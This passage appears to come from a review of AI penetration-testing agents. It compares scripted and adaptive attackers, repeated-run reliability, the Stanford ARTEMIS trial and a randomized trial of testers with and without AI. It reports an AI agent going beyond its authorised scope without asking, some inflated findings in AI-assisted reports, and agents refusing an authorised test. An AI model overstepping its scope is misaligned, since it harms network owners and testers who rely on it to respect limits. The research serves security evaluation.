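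Extra attempts also give the defenders more chances to notice the attacker. If each action has a 2% chance of detection, an attacker stays unseen about 82% of the time over ten actions, but only about 2% of the time over two hundred. An attacker with one alternative per step needs about eleven actions and reaches the goal unseen about 73% of the time, compared with 28% for the script. But an attacker who needs two hundred actions reaches the goal unseen less often than the script, even if it is certain to complete every step.

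These figures assume that attempts are independent, but whatever blocked the first attempt will often block the second. The alternatives may also be too similar, because the same model generates them all. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), one language model played five attacker groups on identical systems, and the five converged on overlapping techniques. Moskal, Laney and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case in *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie*. They showed GPT-3.5 one service at a time and repeated each test ten times. For two of the vulnerable services, it proposed the same wrong action all ten times, so the extra attempts didn't help.

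Detections aren't independent either. An action that no alert rule covers can run a thousand times undetected. In Holm and Helgeson's cyber range, Caldera ran about 9,000 actions when it started with administrator rights on Windows and about 25,000 when it started on Linux. The Windows runs still set off far more alerts, because the monitoring software could log more of Caldera's activity there. An attacker can also choose actions that are harder to detect. Bounty Hunter, the planner that Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues built for Caldera, has a stealth setting. With this setting turned up, the planner picked the less detectable of two ways to gather the same information.

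### Planners before language models

In *Automated Adversary Emulation* (2018), Miller, Alford and colleagues at MITRE made one of the few direct comparisons between fixed and adaptive attacks, and it involved no language model. They argue that an attacker can't plan a whole intrusion in advance. An exploit either works or fails, so a script can include a branch for each outcome. But stealing the passwords stored on a machine may yield nothing, a password that works immediately, or accounts the attacker didn't know existed, and nobody can write a branch for an unknown account.

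Their planner therefore draws up several plans, takes only the first step of the best one, checks the result and plans again. In a simulated network, this beat both a fixed sequence of actions and a "greedy" strategy that skipped the planning. However, guessing the layout of the unseen parts of the network made the method too slow for a real tool. The team put a simpler planner into Caldera and found that it could take over whole lab networks, but they had not tested it rigorously.

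Replanning helped Bounty Hunter in one demonstration. When its first attempt to find an administrator's password failed, it switched to another method, got the password and took control of the Windows domain. A script without that alternative would have stopped. However, Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues did not run a script on the same network, and they had deliberately weakened the machines, for example by turning off the antivirus.

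Holm and Helgeson ran a much larger trial, with 283 tests of six hours each. They tested four automated attackers, none of which used a language model, on copies of the same 56-machine network. Lore broke into 97% of the machines on average and Caldera into 7%. Infection Monkey, which tries to spread from machine to machine, and Deep Exploit, which uses a neural network to rank known exploits, broke into none.

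All four tools adapt to results at least a little, so the test did not compare fixed scripts with adaptive attackers. It does show that a tool's performance depends heavily on the actions available to it. Lore can use roughly 6,000 techniques and combine them, for instance by cracking a stolen password and using it on another machine. Holm and Helgeson think Lore's rules mattered far more than its machine learning, because the rules made the necessary actions possible. Both work at the Swedish agency that built Lore, and they acknowledge that the test network resembled ones Lore had encountered before.

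### What APT-Agent's 84% measures

*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, May 2026) reports that a system of the same name, built on a language model, completed attacks from start to finish in 59 of 70 runs (84.29%). A baseline called Script Kiddie did so in 34 runs (48.57%) and PentestGPT in 13 (18.57%).

Despite its name, Script Kiddie is an adaptive attacker, though a simpler one. "Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who runs other people's programs, and Li and colleagues use the name for the agent in Moskal and colleagues' 2023 paper. That agent uses a language model to choose the next stage of the attack and a command, runs the command, has the model summarise the output and repeats the cycle.

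PentestGPT also adapts, but its original design relies on a person to carry out its advice. Li and colleagues allowed that person only to copy, paste and give simple prompts based on PentestGPT's feedback. They counted any run that needed more than three interventions as a failure. These limits kept human expertise out of the comparison, but they meant PentestGPT was tested in a way its designers had not intended.

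The test conditions were otherwise the same for all three systems. Each used GPT-4o to attack Metasploitable 2, a free practice machine with many well-documented weaknesses. Each system made ten attempts on each of seven services to retrieve a particular file. When an attack involved guessing a password, the researchers supplied a short list that included the right one.

One adaptive design beat two others, but the comparison didn't include a script, so it can't show that adaptation beats one. Anyone who knew the seven weaknesses could presumably write a script that exploited them nearly every time.

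Li and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of adaptation when they removed parts of their own system, APT-Agent. It has a checker that corrects the names of attack modules the model has garbled or invented, and a memory that records which commands worked and which failed. The full system succeeded in 59 of 70 runs. It succeeded in 50 without the checker, 46 without the memory, and 38 without either. Because the agent needs the memory to avoid repeating failed commands, the drop from 59 to 46 roughly measures how much learning from failure helped.

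That fall is about 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 33. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 70 runs cover only seven services. Even without the memory, the agent could respond to its latest result, which a fixed script can't do. The paper also reports that the memory cut the average length of the final stage on one service from 52 steps to 3, which is puzzling because the paper gives a limit of 30 steps per stage.

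Success on Metasploitable 2 may also be weak evidence of success on a network. Holm and Helgeson observe that breaking into such a machine seldom requires a chain of dependent steps. Deep Exploit, which was built for targets of this kind, failed in all of its roughly 2,000 exploit attempts in the cyber range.

A comparison on web applications is slightly closer to a test of a script against an agent. In *AWE*, Jaswal and Baghel (2026) present a system that follows a set procedure for each type of weakness and uses a language model to tailor the inputs. They compared it with MAPTA, an agent that plans more freely. AWE solved 54 of 104 web challenges, while MAPTA solved 80. AWE was faster, averaging 53 seconds to MAPTA's 191, and did better on some of the weaknesses it had procedures for. It solved 87% of the challenges on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile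 code, about 30 percentage points more than MAPTA.

MAPTA's 26-challenge lead over AWE could owe as much to its model and test conditions as to its freedom to plan. MAPTA used GPT-5, which is stronger than the Claude Sonnet 4 that AWE used, and its overall score came from its developers' own evaluation, which had generous limits on time and computing. It is still plausible that set procedures do better on problems their author foresaw and that a freer agent does better elsewhere.

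### Four hundred runs against one target

An adaptive attacker may behave differently each time, so a single run can mislead. Erdem measured this variation in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (May 2026). Four models each attacked the same purpose-built machine 100 times. The machine had a web shop with a flawed database search, a login service with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in. A run counted as a full success if the model broke into all three.

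| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | 95% confidence interval | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77–91% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51–70% | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46–65% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 18–34% | 11 |

The intervals in the table can be approximated from the standard error. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 56 of 100 runs, so its standard error is the square root of 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 100, or about 0.05. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 56% gives a range from about 46% to 66%. The table uses the Wilson interval, which Erdem prefers. It works better near 0% and 100%, and here it gives almost the same answer. With only six successes in ten runs, the Wilson interval would run from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to be much use for comparing two tools.

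The models failed in different ways. Qwen declared the job finished too early in 52 runs. In 23 runs, GPT-4o-mini used all 25 of its steps before compromising every service. It followed 98 different sequences of attack stages in its 100 runs, while Gemini followed 48.

Claude scored 61 because Anthropic's overloaded servers cut short 39 of its runs. All its other runs succeeded. An earlier draft of the study counted the server errors as refusals by the model, until Erdem went back through the logs.

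Gemini's results show how badly the independence assumption can fail. It broke into the three services in 92, 92 and 85 runs. If those outcomes were independent, it would have broken into all three in about 72 runs and almost never missed all three. Instead, it broke into all three in 85 runs and none in eight. The target machine didn't respond to the usual check for whether a computer is switched on. In those eight runs, Gemini accepted a scan result that the target seemed to be down. It then stopped, so this one early mistake made it miss all three services.

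How often to repeat an adaptive test depends on what the owner wants to learn. A good model needs only a few runs to show that a full break-in is possible (see the last column of the table). Ruling out a weakness takes more runs. Qwen found the database flaw in 44 of its 100 runs, so a single clean report from it would be weak evidence that the flaw was absent. Qwen would need six runs to bring the chance of missing the flaw below 5%. The six-run figure and the table's last column both treat runs as independent, which is optimistic if a model misses the same flaws in every run.

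Measuring an improvement takes the most runs. Erdem recommends at least 30 for each combination of model and target, which is enough to detect only large differences, such as a fall from 50% to 19%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, an owner would need nearly 400 runs before the repair and the same number after. Erdem compares the cost of a run to another tool's 30 to 60 cents, so the model fees for nearly 800 runs might come to a few hundred dollars. Resetting the target for each run would probably be a bigger obstacle than the fees.

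This study had no scripted baseline either. The models' instructions specified which standard tools to use and the order of the stages, and the surrounding software kept them going when they got stuck. A script that ran the same tools in the same order would presumably have found all three weaknesses nearly every time.

### Persistence, volume or ingenuity?

Some researchers think AI attackers succeed mainly because they are tireless. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) lists their advantages as systematic searching, attacking several targets at once, and lower cost. However, one tool with a rigid plan found nothing on the live network in that trial.

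A large number of actions achieves very little by itself. Infection Monkey carried out about 130,000 actions in each of Holm and Helgeson's Linux tests, mostly by checking more than 65,000 possible addresses on one part of the network, and broke into nothing. Caldera's 200 or so duplicate implants on its Linux starting machine got it no further. Lore set off about 10,000 serious alerts per test, only slightly more than Infection Monkey's 8,700, but took over nearly the whole network. Repeated attempts help when each one differs from the last, which APT-Agent's memory makes more likely.

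More findings don't necessarily mean more important ones. In a neighbouring field, *AI-Driven Fuzzing for Vulnerability Assessment of 5G Traffic Steering Algorithms* (2026) compared traditional tests of mobile-network software with AI-driven fuzzing, which feeds a system unusual inputs to make it fail. Across 300 runs each, the AI-driven method found 34.2% more weaknesses but only 5.8% more critical failures (200 compared with 189). The difference in critical failures is significant under some statistical tests but not others.

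The best sign of something like ingenuity is in Erdem's logs. A document on the file server contained login details, and Qwen tried them on the login service in 57 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49, though nobody had told them to. Claude and Gemini never did. They tended to follow the suggested order, which put the login service before the file server, so they had no stolen password to try when they reached the login service. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually departed from that order and began with the file server, which gave them the login details in time to use them.

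Reusing a stolen password is not a new idea, and a programmer could script it in advance. The evidence so far suggests that adaptive tools succeed more by persistently trying different known methods than by inventing new ones. This may be partly because the targets were practice machines with well-known weaknesses, where trying the standard methods thoroughly works well and cleverer attacks add little. The APT-Agent and 400-run studies also used old models, so neither can establish how much ingenuity adds in current ones.

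### What a fair trial would hold constant

Very few studies have run a fixed script and an AI agent against the same target under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues' benchmark came close, and in it a template-based scanner beat two fully autonomous GPT-4o agents. Claims that scripts are weak are much more common. For example, Yin (2026), in *Autonomous Threat Emulation and Detection Using Agentic AI*, writes that traditional frameworks leave defenders "reliant on static tests that quickly become obsolete". Testing that claim would require rerunning the same scripts over months as the network and its attackers changed. Researchers who attack AI models rather than networks have found that fixed sets of attacks understate what adaptive attackers achieve.

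In a fair trial, the script and the agent would differ only in how they choose the next action. Both would start with the same access and knowledge, on a network that the testers reset before every run. They would have the same time limit and library of actions, and would carry out those actions through the same software, since the software affects the traces in the logs.

The result also depends on what the script's author knows. Someone who has seen the target can write a script that will almost certainly succeed, while a script written for a very different network will almost certainly fail. As a reasonable compromise, the testers could show the author one typical company network and then run the script on several others of the same kind. The agent's designers should see the same network beforehand. The testers could also close one attack route partway through the trial without telling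 either side, since coping with surprises is supposed to be the agent's main advantage.

A third attacker would help explain the result: a script that tries prepared alternatives in a fixed order whenever a step fails. If this script did as well as the agent, persistence would be enough to explain the agent's lead over the plain script. If the agent still did better, its advantage over this script would come from how it chooses its steps.

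The trial would also need defenders, because without them an attacker that takes two hundred noisy actions is no more likely to be caught than one that takes ten quiet ones. *ZERO-APT* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations of AI attackers for using targets that neither detect nor respond. It adds a defender that uses a language model to read the logs, at three levels of difficulty. The weakest has noisy logs and no detection rules, the middle has clean logs and four rules, and the strongest also has information about the attacker's habits. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) runs the same AI attacker with and without AI defenders. Adding a scripted attacker to either design would show whether an agent's extra attempts help it more than they help the defenders detect it. An AI defender may act differently each time, so the testers would need even more runs.

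The testers should count valid findings, serious findings and false positives separately, along with the number of actions and alerts, and log server outages as outages. They should also spread their runs over many networks, because a hundred runs on one network give a good estimate of the success rate there but almost no information about the rate on other networks.

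## How do AI tools compare with human testers?

Researchers seldom test AI agents and people on the same target. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that 12% of papers on security agents compare them with humans. The best evidence for penetration testing comes from two trials. In 2025, one group had several agents and ten professionals test a university's live network. In 2026, another group gave half of its 40 testers an AI agent, barred the other half from using AI, and also ran the agent by itself.

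### From a claim to a valid finding

To decide which of a tester's claims counted, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, first split each report into separate claims and removed repeats. They treated two claims as the same if they named the same machine, weak point and result. They then checked each remaining claim against the test records and accepted it only if the tester had demonstrated an effect on security that mattered in its own right. For example, a tester who could already read a database got no extra credit for copying more data out of it.

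This left 128 distinct findings. Two experts independently rated the severity of each one on a five-level scale, from informational (1 point) to critical (8 points). A third expert reviewed any disagreement, and the three settled it by discussion and majority vote.

The first two experts agreed on 115 findings, or 89.8%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so Yu and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

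κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their raw agreement of 89.8% and kappa of 0.859 imply that about 28% agreement would be expected by chance. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.912, which suggests that most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. High agreement means the experts used the scale in the same way, but it doesn't show that one critical finding matters as much as four low ones, as the weights of 8 and 2 imply.

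On a practice target, assessors can compare reports with an answer key. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this when the wording is vague. A language model lists every entry in the key that a reported finding could plausibly match, and an algorithm then pairs findings with entries so that each entry counts only once. Suppose finding A could match entry 1 or entry 2, while finding B could match only entry 1. The algorithm gives entry 2 to A and entry 1 to B, so both count. A careless scorer might give entry 1 to A and dismiss B as a duplicate.

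If the key is incomplete, a real weakness missing from it looks like a false positive. Conde and colleagues therefore want experts to review unmatched findings periodically and update the key. A live network has no key. Assessors can still work out what share of a tester's claims are valid, but not what share of the network's weaknesses the tester found.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

Lin, Jones and colleagues describe their 2025 trial in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, which was released that December and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The target was Stanford's computer science network, according to Jones (2025) in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. The network had about 8,000 machines, most running Unix-type systems, and the researchers neither added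 nor removed any.

Each of the ten professionals received a student-level account and an identical attack machine. Several had previously found serious flaws in software with hundreds of thousands of users, and one ran a testing firm. They had access for four days and worked actively for up to ten hours.

The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that keeps a task list and assigns jobs to sub-agents, up to eight of which ran at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. If the supervisor marks the work finished before time runs out, ARTEMIS summarises progress, clears the model's context and starts a new session.

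ARTEMIS ran twice. One run used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated five supervisor models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both runs lasted 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

The mixed-model run came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and 9 of its 11 findings were valid. The GPT-5 run, which cost less per hour than a professional, came seventh, with 6 of its 11 findings valid. Together, the professionals submitted 71 findings, of which 69 were valid, covering 49 distinct weaknesses. Each professional found at least one critical weakness.

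### What the ranking depends on

Lin and colleagues gave each valid finding points for severity and for technical complexity, and added them up:

total score = sum of (severity weight + complexity)

The severity weights were 8 for critical, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. Complexity combined two ratings on a ten-point scale, D for how hard the weakness was to detect and E for how hard it was to exploit. A tester earned D + E for exploiting the weakness and D − 0.2E for only confirming that it was there.

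For example, a default password on a server's management controller was critical, with D and E both at 3, so exploiting it earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. A tester who confirmed but did not exploit an outdated controller, with D = 2 and E = 5, earned 2 − 1 + 8 = 9 points.

Lin and colleagues wanted to reward skill, and they acknowledge that this departs from normal practice, which favours weaknesses that are easy to exploit. Their scoring can therefore give a critical flaw and a minor one the same number of points. Most of the professionals found a device that let anyone take control of a Windows computer. That flaw was critical but trivially easy (D and E were both 1), so it earned 10 points. A low-severity flaw in a web page, with D and E both at 4, also earned 10, although the owner would presumably be more concerned about the Windows computer.

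The table re-ranks all 15 scored entrants by severity points alone and by the number of valid findings alone. Ranks are in brackets, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| Tester | Published score | Severity points | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 111.4 (1) | 44 (4) | 13 (1=) |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 95.2 (2) | 54 (2) | 9 (3) |
| Human 2 | 90.0 (3) | 45 (3) | 8 (4) |
| Human 4 | 85.8 (4) | 64 (1) | 13 (1=) |
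| Human 5 | 68.4 (5) | 41 (5) | 7 (5=) |
| Human 3 | 65.0 (6) | 39 (6) | 7 (5=) |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 (7) | 29 (7=) | 6 (7=) |
| Human 8 | 53.0 (8) | 29 (7=) | 4 (10=) |
| Human 9 | 48.0 (9) | 24 (11) | 5 (9) |
| Human 10 | 39.0 (10) | 26 (9=) | 6 (7=) |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 38.6 (11) | 26 (9=) | 4 (10=) |
| Human 6 | 26.4 (12) | 18 (12) | 3 (14=) |
| Human 7 | 25.4 (13) | 13 (13=) | 3 (14=) |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 (14) | 13 (13=) | 4 (10=) |
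| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 19.4 (15) | 12 (15) | 4 (10=) |

The weighting changes the human testers' rankings most. On severity, Human 1 falls from first to fourth. Human 4 rises from fourth to first, having reported many seriously outdated systems without exploiting most of them. The better ARTEMIS run ranks second or third on every measure.

ARTEMIS's exact rank is uncertain. The paper reports 64 severity points for Human 4, but its list of Human 4's findings adds up to 72. The missing 8 points would raise Human 4's total to 93.8, only 1.4 behind ARTEMIS. The assessors also rated ARTEMIS's report of outdated remote-login software critical, but they rated similar reports from Human 1 and CyAgent medium. The reports may concern different servers, but if ARTEMIS's had also been rated medium, its total would have been 90.2 instead of 95.2.

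This formula also deducts no points for false positives, although someone has to investigate each one. Based on the published scores, a penalty of more than 2.6 points for each of ARTEMIS's two invalid findings would have put it behind Human 2, who had none. None of these changes would bring ARTEMIS close to fifth place, so the trial supports a top-four ranking more strongly than second place.

The preparation wasn't equal either. Human 1 did a lot of reconnaissance on the public part of the network before receiving the attack machine. According to an appendix, the researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing its approach with Human 2's. The appendix doesn't specify whether the better run used that version. If it did, ARTEMIS benefited indirectly from a strong competitor's work on the same network.

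### Where people and the agent differed

ARTEMIS used typed commands and struggled with tasks that needed a graphical interface. The device that exposed the Windows computer had to be operated through a browser. Eight of the ten professionals found the weakness, but ARTEMIS looked up the device's software online, reported some minor configuration faults and moved on.

The same limitation caused false positives. In one case, a web server responded to a failed login by showing the login page again with a code meaning that the page had loaded successfully. ARTEMIS took the code as proof that a default password had worked. A person would have seen the login page and known that the login had failed.

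Using the command line helped both ARTEMIS runs get into an old server-management controller. Its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page, and the professionals gave up, although six of them found a weakness in a newer controller of the same kind. Lin and colleagues say every human missed the old controller. However, their list credits one human with finding default passwords on a controller from an old generation, so the claim presumably concerns one particular server.

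Better tools may fix AI agents' weakness with interfaces. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that two research agents failed both web challenges in a contest, even with the strongest model available to them, mainly because they had little support for interactive web sessions. A proprietary agent with better support solved both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the same contest, agents did better than people at cryptography and digital forensics, while people did better at reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code).

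ARTEMIS and the professionals also divided their time differently. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate. Human 2 noted a promising directory server but never returned to it, though other participants went on to report it. But the best professionals were more likely to use a weakness to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and look elsewhere.

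To learn why ARTEMIS had missed some of the humans' findings, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them at five levels of detail. Each attempt lasted up to two hours. ARTEMIS found all four weaknesses at least once, but it found one, a flaw in a database search, only with the most detailed hint. The researchers conclude that it had more trouble recognising where a weakness might be than exploiting it. ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each level, so the evidence for this is suggestive at best.

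### Good scores elsewhere, poor results here

Incalmo, which had done very well on simulated company networks, found nothing at Stanford because its rigid task plan got stuck at early reconnaissance. MAPTA, which had solved most of its web challenges, and Claude Code also scored zero, but because they refused the task. Their scores therefore don't show how well they would have attacked the network, especially since the same models worked on it inside ARTEMIS.

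Scores on capture-the-flag puzzles were also a poor guide to performance on the live network. On the Cybench puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, ranking seventh, and 19.4 with CyAgent, ranking last.

The difference probably has a lot to do with how long each tool kept working. CyAgent finished in under two hours and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in 17 minutes, according to Jones, while ARTEMIS was still submitting findings after eight and a half hours. A puzzle ends once its one answer is found, so puzzle results barely measure a tool's ability to keep track of thousands of machines. CyAgent and Codex mostly reported the kinds of weaknesses a scanner finds, sometimes with one extra step to confirm them.

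Even so, each configuration was run only once, so the better result could be due to luck rather than a better scaffold. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for proper statistical tests. Nine valid findings out of 11 is consistent with a long-run rate of about 52% to 95%.

The paper gives two other limits. The testers had ten hours, whereas professional tests usually last one or two weeks, and the shorter time may have favoured an agent that can investigate several machines at once. The IT staff also knew about the trial and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. The target was therefore highly realistic but the defence was not, and the trial provides no evidence that ARTEMIS could have avoided being caught.

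Gray Swan, which employs Jones and took part in the study, sells security testing for AI systems. Jones's account of the trial ends with an offer of a demonstration, so the company gains if readers find the results alarming. The results are also dated, since all the models are from 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them.

### Testers with and without an AI agent

Most testers now use AI in their own work. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, 103 of them in security jobs, and found that 159 had used language models for penetration testing in the past year. General coding agents such as Claude Code were the most common type of tool.

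Respondents used the models more than they trusted them. For choosing which weaknesses to attack, 92.9% used a model in at least about a quarter of cases, but only 44.2% thought a model could do this alone or with light checking. About three-quarters of users checked a model's output substantially before acting on it. Even if a system were technically able to run a whole test, 85% of respondents would still want a human involved, most often to control risk and keep the test within safe limits. The respondents were volunteers, and nearly all responses came from mainland China, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

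Yu and colleagues recruited 40 testers, paired them mainly by experience, and randomly chose one in each pair to have access to Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. The other could not use any language model. Each tester had eight hours and a separate copy of the same purpose-built network, and started with only one address and a statement of the scope.

The network had an outer zone facing the internet and three internal zones that a tester could reach only by breaking in. The researchers used the same severity weights as the Stanford trial but gave no points for complexity.

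| Result | With AI (20 testers) | Without AI (20 testers) | Agent alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Testers who reached internal systems | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Testers who acted outside the scope | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 505 | 8 | 73 |

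In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI had both the higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference, at least 18 pairs would favor the same group only about four times in 10,000. Extra high and critical findings account for 78% of the gap in mean scores, so the AI did more than add minor findings. This is much stronger evidence than the Stanford ranking because the study used random assignment and had enough people to average out some of the luck.

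If nearly all testers now use AI, those barred from using it were working in an unfamiliar way, and some may have lost practice at testing without it. Their median of two findings in eight hours may therefore understate what testers could do before they had these tools.

Access to the internal zones explains most of the difference in how many machines the testers compromised. On average, testers with AI had findings on 5.70 machines or other assets, compared with 2.55 for those without. Among the testers who got inside, the averages were almost the same, 7.77 with AI and 8.00 without. AI may still have helped testers once they were inside, because only three people got in without it, and they were probably among the most skilled in their group.

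AI assistance also led testers towards the same route. Of the 13 AI-assisted testers who got inside, 12 entered through the same web application. Two of the three unaided testers got in through the network's gateway, which no AI-assisted tester did. The unaided testers made 16 findings that the AI-assisted group missed, including ten rated high and one critical, while the AI-assisted group made 58 that the unaided group missed. A network owner who hired only AI-assisted testers using one model would therefore get more findings overall but could miss the same serious weaknesses each time.

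### The best humans

A tester without AI had the highest score in the trial, 158, and a human also came first at Stanford. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 AI-agent teams with 958 human teams on 36 challenges in a much larger puzzle contest, held in November 2025. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* adds that this advantage shrank to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams, and that the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

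Top scores are a poor way to compare groups of different sizes, because the larger group has more chances to include someone exceptional. The contest had eight times as many human teams as AI teams, and Stanford had ten humans and two ARTEMIS runs. The groups in Yu and colleagues' trial were equal in size, so comparing top scores is fairest there, but the result still rests on one person. The pattern suggests that AI helps average testers more than the best ones, which would fit the shrinking advantage in the contest.

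### More claims to check, and more trespassing

Testers with AI also submitted far more candidate findings for the assessors to read, 411 compared with 139 from the unaided group. The assessors rejected 25.5% of the AI-assisted findings, and the averages imply that they rejected about 19% of the others. The rejection rate was only moderately higher with AI, but the number of rejected findings was about 105, compared with about 27 for the unaided group.

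Some of the errors would have misled an owner. One report described a suspected flaw in password resets as an account takeover, although the tester had never reset a password or logged in. Another named the wrong machine as the source of stolen passwords. The evidence for a single finding was often scattered over several files, so the assessors had to piece it together. But when one tester told the agent to review its report, it found inconsistencies, repeated the test and updated the details.

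The out-of-scope actions are the trial's most worrying result. Yu and colleagues counted each operation against an unauthorised machine, and each scan of an unauthorised part of the network, as one action. Four testers with AI took between 85 and 133 such actions each, or 87% of the AI-assisted total. Even without those four and their partners, 11 of 16 testers with AI went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 without AI.

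The testers had told the agent the scope at the start. In one run, while checking two authorised parts of the network, it found an extra part and tested it without asking. In another, it proposed an out-of-scope network as one of several options. When the tester picked that option, the agent treated the choice as permission and continued even after identifying the network as outside the original scope.

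This matches the survey responses. Among respondents who mostly gave the AI a goal and let it plan the steps, 43.3% named straying beyond the scope or safety limits as a frequent problem, compared with 5.6% of those who used it only for help with small tasks.

Lin and colleagues, by contrast, saw no out-of-scope actions from any human or agent at Stanford. A member of the research team watched each agent throughout and could stop it at any time. The two trials also differed in their models, scaffolds and networks, so this supervision may not explain the difference.

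### What the people added

The agent working alone scored 76, more than the average tester with AI, but it never reached an internal system. The score adds up severity points, so a tester can score well by finding many weaknesses in the outer zone, even if none of them gives access to internal systems. For an owner who wants to know whether an intruder could reach the core of the network, a handful of findings that include a way in is more useful than 22 that don't.

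In the recordings, Yu and colleagues identified 1,131 interventions by the 20 testers who worked with AI. In nearly half, the testers told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth, they restricted or stopped what it was doing. The agent changed direction or added a new one after about a third of all interventions.

A few of these decisions greatly affected how far the agents got. When one agent reported that it had exhausted every route, its tester told it to look further, and it found another foothold and got inside. A second tester accepted a similar report and stopped. A third was making no progress with one web application and moved the agent to another, from which it reached the internal network. The agent working alone had kept exploring the first application.

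Forgetting may also have played a part. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, summarises a review of 111 studies in which agents lost track of passwords, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. A human partner can remind the agent of something it found hours earlier, and at least two testers did this when the agent left results out of its reports.

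Yu and colleagues argue that people and AI together reached parts of the network that neither could easily reach alone. Their comparison with unaided people supports this well, but their comparison with the agent alone is much weaker evidence because they ran the agent alone only once. Even if the agent had the same 65% chance of getting inside as the AI-assisted testers, a single run would fail about a third of the time.

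### Would stronger models change the result?

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Yu and colleagues chose it partly because it would carry out authorised tests without frequent safety interruptions. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that the model scored 88.1 on CyberGym, a benchmark based on real software weaknesses, ahead of every rival with a listed score. It was weaker on other tests of practical work, such as the programming benchmark ProgramBench, where it scored 20.3 against 37.0 for Claude Opus 5.

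Open-weight models as a group trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at four to seven months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven.

At the current pace, AI tools can improve a lot in a few months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor have also beaten the hardest simulated network that the British institute has built.

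The lone agent's failure to get inside is therefore the result most likely to change. A stronger model might have abandoned the first web application without being told, and the human partner would then have added less. The gap between testers with and without AI would probably widen, since the unaided testers would do no better. The number of out-of-scope actions is harder to predict. A stronger model might follow the scope more reliably, but it would also get further into the network and find more systems it had no permission to touch.

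## How close are simulated networks to real ones?

GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run they completed. Whether they could break into a real company's network depends partly on how closely the simulation resembles it. Researchers test AI attackers in six main settings, listed here from least to most realistic: question sets, capture-the-flag tasks, single vulnerable servers, cyber ranges, real software and live networks. The order is rough because realism has several parts. For example, tests on real software often leave out the surrounding network, which cyber ranges simulate in full.

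### Questions and puzzles

A question set tests a model's knowledge of security. It is easy to mark, but the model never has to run a command or respond to an unexpected result. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) cites CAIBench, a collection of security tests. Models that scored about 70% on its knowledge questions scored only about 20% to 40% in multi-step attack-and-defence scenarios.

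Capture-the-flag tasks require a model to act, but they usually test one skill at a time. AISI has 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security, graded from novice to expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. By May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite, so evaluators can no longer use those tasks to tell which of the best models is stronger.

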